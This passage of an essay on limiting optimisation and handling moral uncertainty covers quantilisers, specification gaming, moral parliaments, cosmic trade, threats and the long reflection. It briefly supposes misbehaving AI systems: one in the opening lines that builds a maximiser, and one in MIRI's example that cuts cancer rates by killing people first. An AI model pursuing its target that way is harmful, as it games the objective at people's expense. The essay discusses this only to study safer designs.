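The standard can lead back to maximising. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that a satisficing AI system might build a maximiser, since maximising is an extremely effective way to reach a threshold. A government could do the same by creating an agency with orders to produce as much knowledge as it can. Uncertainty has a similar effect. Officials who want to be as sure as possible of reaching 40 units every year will keep adding laboratories in case some fail, because they are now maximising the probability of having enough knowledge.

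### Choosing at random from the best options

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a more exact way to hold back. Her quantiliser is the kind of limited optimiser that Cross and colleagues recommend. It works like this:

1. Start with a baseline, which gives each option the probability that an ordinary decision-maker would choose it.
2. Rank the options by how well they score on the target.
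3. Keep the best fraction, q, of the baseline probability.
4. Choose at random from what remains, in proportion to the baseline probabilities.

If q is 0.1, the quantiliser picks from the top 10%. If q is 1, it copies the baseline. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser over the options in the baseline.

The method limits harm that nobody thought to include in the target. Write γ(a) for the baseline probability of an option a, and Q(a) for the quantiliser's probability of choosing it. The options it keeps have a total baseline probability of q. Scaling them up so that they total 1 means dividing by q, and every other option gets a probability of zero, so

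Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q

An option that straddles the cut-off keeps only part of its probability, so the limit holds for it as well. Now let c(a) be the unforeseen harm from option a, which can't be negative. Multiply both sides by c(a) and add up the results for all the options:

Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) × c(a)

The left side is the quantiliser's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the baseline's. With q = 0.1, the quantiliser's expected harm is at most ten times the baseline's. If ordinary policies cause 50 unforeseen deaths on average, the quantiliser's policy will cause at most 500 on average. This bound holds whatever the harm is, even if the harmful policies have the best scores.

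The 1,000 policies from the discussion of Goodhart's law illustrate the drawback of this safety. Officials see a score for each policy that is half error. Suppose all 1,000 are equally likely in the baseline, and that they may include one disastrous policy, which has the top score.

| q | Average true value if no policy is disastrous | Chance of choosing the disastrous policy if there is one |
| --- | --- | --- |
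| 1 (copies the baseline) | 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 1.9 | 10% |
| 0.001 (picks the top score) | 2.3 | 100% |

With q = 0.1, the officials keep about half of the benefit of maximising and reduce the chance of disaster from certainty to 1%.

How a quantiliser behaves depends on its baseline. MIRI gives the example of an AI system that could reduce cancer rates by making more people die of something else first. A quantiliser is unlikely to do this if such actions are very rare in its baseline. For the same reason, it probably won't hand its decisions to a maximiser. But a baseline taken from the policies of past governments would include conquest and slavery, and a limit of ten times their average harm would still allow a great deal of harm. That baseline might also contain nothing as unusual as moving people away from a dying Sun.

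Repeated choices weaken the guarantee. Suppose six laws are harmless separately but together let one person seize power, and the baseline probability of passing all six is one in ten million. A government that chooses each law with its own 0.1-quantiliser could pass all six with a probability of up to one in ten, because the factor of ten applies six times. It could avoid this by ranking whole plans and choosing from the top 10%. But if a plan covers 1,000 independent yearly choices whose scores follow a bell curve, the average improvement per year is about a thirtieth of what choosing separately each year would give. A civilisation that wants the guarantee to last for thousands of years can therefore do very little optimising.

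The target may also leave out benefits. If ordinary policies do a lot of unforeseen harm and an equal amount of unforeseen good, the quantiliser could multiply the harm by ten and lose all the good. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that quantilising offers the best guarantee when there is a limit on how far the target can underrate an option. Without that limit, either copying the baseline or maximising offers a better guarantee.

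Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated games, using misleading scores and records of how people played. In one game, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop along, but the score rewarded leaning forward, so a system that maximised the score leaned over and fell. The quantilisers did better than the maximisers in all three games. The most selective quantiliser also clearly beat simply imitating the human players at hopping, but in the other two games the quantilisers did slightly worse than imitation. The experiments therefore support avoiding maximisation more clearly than they support quantilising.

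### A parliament of theories

A quantiliser limits how far a society pursues its target, but doesn't help people who aren't sure which target is right. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops a suggestion of Bostrom's for this problem. You imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to how likely you think it is to be true. The delegates bargain, then vote, and you do what they decide.

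In their example, a woman called Kira is choosing dinner. She has 40% credence in a theory that counts only human welfare and favours the pork pie, because she would enjoy it most. She has 30% credence in one that also counts pigs but not clams, and favours linguine with clams. She has 10% credence in one that counts all animals and favours lentil curry, and 20% in one that simply forbids pork.

If Kira follows her favourite theory, she eats the pie, although she thinks doing so is probably wrong. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she eats the clams, which she thinks have a 50% chance of being permissible. Both methods ignore how much is at stake. Under her favourite theory, the pie is only a slightly nicer meal, while under others, eating it is a serious wrong. She could instead average the theories' scores, weighted by her credence in each. But a theory on which killing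 an insect is as bad as killing a person might then determine most of her decisions, even if she thinks it is almost certainly false.

That theory would have very few delegates in the parliament, however high the stakes would be if it were true. Newberry and Ord suggest a voting rule under which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Without deals, the pie would win 40% of the time. But the 40 delegates who favour it would lose little by switching to curry, so the others could offer them support in return on something that matters more for human welfare. Under majority rule, a group with 51 of the 100 delegates would have no reason to bargain with the other 49.

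The method also works for the 100-unit society. Suppose people have 50% credence that only research matters, 30% that only freedom does and 20% that only welfare does. Under each theory, a split's score is the square root of the amount it gives to the good that theory values.

| Theory | Delegates | Average score if they hold the lottery | Score if they agree on (50, 30, 20) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
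| Research | 50 | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| Freedom | 30 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| Welfare | 20 | 2.0 | 4.5 |

All three groups do better by agreeing because the first units of a good are worth more than the last. If every unit were worth the same, the research delegates would get 50 on average from either the lottery or the agreement, and none of the three groups would gain by agreeing.

Somebody still has to decide what the parliament votes on, which Newberry and Ord leave largely to common sense. Setting the credences is a bigger problem for a whole society. One person can consult their own beliefs, but a government would have to choose whose beliefs count, and those with most at stake may be animals or people born later. The lottery can also select a terrible option. If a theory with 1% credence favours ending all life, that option has a 1% chance of winning unless the other delegates offer the theory's delegates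 enough to change their votes.

A simpler rule is to divide resources among moral theories in proportion to your credence in each, then use each share as that theory recommends. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, find this attractive for charitable donations but show how it can go wrong. In one of their cases, floodwater threatens ten giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. You have enough bricks to block one shaft and save the animals in it. If you block neither, six giraffes and 12 canaries survive, but if you divide the bricks between the shafts, all the animals die.

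Suppose you are equally unsure whether a canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's or a quarter as much. On the first view, saving the canaries is worth 20 and saving the giraffes is worth ten. On the second, the values are five and ten. Tossing a coin to decide which to save is therefore worth 15 on the first view and 7.5 on the second. Leaving both shafts alone is better on both views, since it is worth 18 and nine, going by the number of survivors. (The paper prints 16 and eight, which leads to the same conclusion.) Representatives of the two views could find this option if they talked to each other, but if each spent its share separately, it would ruin the other's plan.

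Separate spending can also cancel out. If someone gives half their money to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity, the number of births may not change. Sandberg's gardeners and the people who want to abolish suffering could waste whole planets this way, with one group spreading wild animals and the other removing them. Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore treat moral uncertainty as a bargaining problem.

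### Trading across the stars

Real groups can bargain too. In *What kinds of grand futures are there?*, Sandberg suggests a trade between stay-at-homes and expansionists. Suppose each side begins with half of Earth and half of the other reachable matter. The stay-at-homes care only about Earth, and the expansionists want as much matter as possible, so each side has half of what it wants. If the stay-at-homes swap their share of the other matter for the rest of Earth, they get everything they want and the expansionists get very nearly everything.

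Forethought's essay "Convergence and Compromise" (2025) describes a similar deal, in which people with ordinary moral views get the whole Milky Way and total utilitarians get all the other galaxies. The utilitarians give up one galaxy out of about 20 billion. A small minority could also do well, just as a millionaire who loves Roman coins can buy most of the ones he wants with a tiny share of the world's wealth, because few other people want them as much.

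These trades work because the groups want different things. Forethought mentions groups that prefer different places or kinds of planet, or differ in their patience or attitude to risk. Two groups may also be able to share the same resources. If one wants bliss and the other wisdom, they could create minds that are both blissful and wise. If such minds achieved 80% of what each group could get by using all the resources for its own goal, both would prefer this to splitting the resources in half.

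Trade helps much less when each group wants as much matter as possible arranged in its own way. Forethought gives the example of two people who care about worship but have different gods, each of whom would gain more from trading with an environmentalist than with the other believer. Two groups that wanted to fill the universe with bliss, but disagreed about which kind of mind felt it most, would have the same difficulty.

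If the correct moral view is one of these, the value it achieves depends mostly on how much its supporters own before they trade. Forethought's rough guess is that if one person in N has altruistic preferences, altruists will make up about ten in N of the people who always want more resources, for whatever purpose. If N is 1,000, that is 1%. Little evidence supports this figure, but it illustrates how a future with plenty of trade could still have very little value on the correct view.

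The groups also have to keep their promises. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make contracts much easier to enforce and to find deals that people would miss. But it warns that trade can fail if power belongs to a few people, because none of them may hold the correct view. A majority could also ban what a minority values most. Timing matters too, because people who are fairly poor may settle for health and comfort, but once they have plenty of both, their remaining wishes may be much harder to satisfy.

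### When bargaining turns into threats

People who can trade can often also make threats. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat many of them unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he refuses, animals may suffer, and if he agrees, he loses resources he could have used well. Either way, he would prefer that Alice didn't exist.

Even rare threats could ruin a good future. Suppose groups use 1% of all resources to carry out threats, and each unit of resources used this way causes suffering 100 times as bad as a unit of the other 99% is good. The harm would then slightly outweigh all the good. People with the correct moral view may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to less scrupulous groups even if nobody carries out a threat.

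Forethought concludes that if groups carry out some threats, a mostly great future is likely only on a fairly narrow set of views. These views hold that value has an upper limit, that the limit applies after bad things are subtracted from good ones, and that bad things don't count for much more than good ones. If society could prevent such threats, trade would produce a mostly great future on most views except those on which value keeps rising in proportion to resources.

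Nobody knows how to prevent threats reliably. Laws against extortion help within a country, but Forethought isn't sure that every group would accept such laws or that the laws would last. Little has been published on the subject, partly because people who study threats worry about making them more likely. In 2018 the researcher Tobias Baumann proposed adopting a "surrogate goal". Bob would genuinely begin to care about preventing something harmless, such as the construction of a certain kind of metal ball, so that Alice would threaten to build one instead of threatening to hurt animals. No animal would suffer if she carried out the threat, but Bob could still lose his resources by giving in to it.

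### Putting off the choice

Perhaps people shouldn't divide up the stars until they understand more. In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes that humanity should first make itself safe from existential catastrophe and then begin a "long reflection", a long period spent working out what kind of future would be best. MacAskill's similar idea, "viatopia", is an intermediate stage from which people would be well placed to reach one of the best futures, whatever that turned out to be. According to *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, people who disagree about nearly everything else might accept such a stage, because each group can hope that further thought will support its own view.

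Reflection could correct more kinds of mistake than any of the other proposals. People who reflect might discover that a target is bad, whereas a quantiliser limits the damage from it. Bostrom's argument about delay implies that 10,000 years of thinking would waste only 0.001% of a billion-year future.

The risk of a catastrophe in the meantime matters far more. If the yearly chance of extinction or permanent tyranny is one in 10,000, there is a 63% chance that one of them happens within the 10,000 years. If the yearly chance is one in a million, the total is about 1%. So the case for a long reflection depends on Ord's first stage, and a society that remained in danger might do better to reflect for only a few decades.

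The participants might never agree. Forethought argues that today's shared support for health and wealth is weak evidence of future agreement. It compares people today to two walkers who start in the same place and are still close together after ten metres, but might not be after 100 miles. Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, and people have reasons to conform. The Mormon Church, for example, gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

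Forethought adds that people might not act on what they learned. If there are moral facts that don't depend on what anybody thinks, they may be so strange that people ignore them or prefer not to learn them. If there aren't, people who begin with different values have little reason to end with the same ones. Forethought seems right to doubt that reflection would bring complete agreement, but reflection could still be worthwhile, because people might notice that an aim rested on a factual mistake or find trades they had missed.

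### What compromise can cost

A monist can object that this caution wastes most of the future. Suppose you have credences of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% in four moral views, exactly one of which is correct. On each view, resources devoted to the others are worthless. The table compares giving all resources to the most likely view with dividing them in proportion to credence, on a scale where 1 is the value if the correct view receives all resources.

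| How value grows with resources | Everything to the favourite | Split by credence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In proportion | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| With the square root | 0.40 | 0.54 |

If value is proportional to resources, compromise does worse on average, even by the unsure person's own estimate. It also achieves at most 40% of the possible value, however well people carry it out. Someone who knew the correct view would see little reason to give up the other 60% or more.

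But the first row assumes that the groups can't find anything they both value, and that backing the wrong view achieves nothing rather than doing harm. If the wrong view filled the stars with suffering, giving it everything would be far worse than zero. The row also assumes one decision-maker with sensible credences, but in practice each group would use the same reasoning to support its own favourite, and they might fight over it. These replies are strong when people have no agreed way to identify the correct view. They are weaker if people ever find one, because a society with good evidence for one view would lose a lot of value by continuing to divide its resources.

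The objection might also tempt people to seek power for themselves. Forethought considers somebody with a billionth of the world's power who expects nobody else to share their values, even after reflection. For them, the future is on course to be worth a hundred-millionth of what it would be if they controlled everything. Becoming 100 times as powerful would raise that to about a millionth. Forethought thinks a talented person could do more good than this in a world where many people would eventually agree, for example by raising the chance of survival by more than one in 100,000. This is a good reply for most people, but a president who already has a large share of the world's power could change the result much more.

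### When keeping options open becomes the aim

A society that feared making the wrong choice could come to maximise the number of choices left. It would use as little matter as possible and forbid anything irreversible. Nobody could leave to settle another star, because that would close off other uses of the star. The government would have to watch everyone who could build a spacecraft, much as a government devoted to order would. It would also stop people from irreversibly altering their own minds or bodies. Counting options also gives no reason to prefer good ones, so a society might work hard to preserve its ability to become a tyranny.

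Few supporters of a long reflection want this. They value open options only because people can later choose well among them. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delaying large-scale space settlement, but it also considers temporary restrictions and rules that would take effect only if the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. These proposals leave room for other aims in the meantime.

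It is hard to decide when the reflection should end. *Mapping Positive Visions* suggests ending it once people have settled the remaining crucial questions or more thought would no longer noticeably improve the decision. The officials who enforce the delay would probably have to judge when that was, and they would lose their powers by announcing it. A fixed end date would be arbitrary, and somebody with a new argument would want to postpone it. But without a fixed date, the officials could keep finding arguments worth hearing and never let anyone leave.
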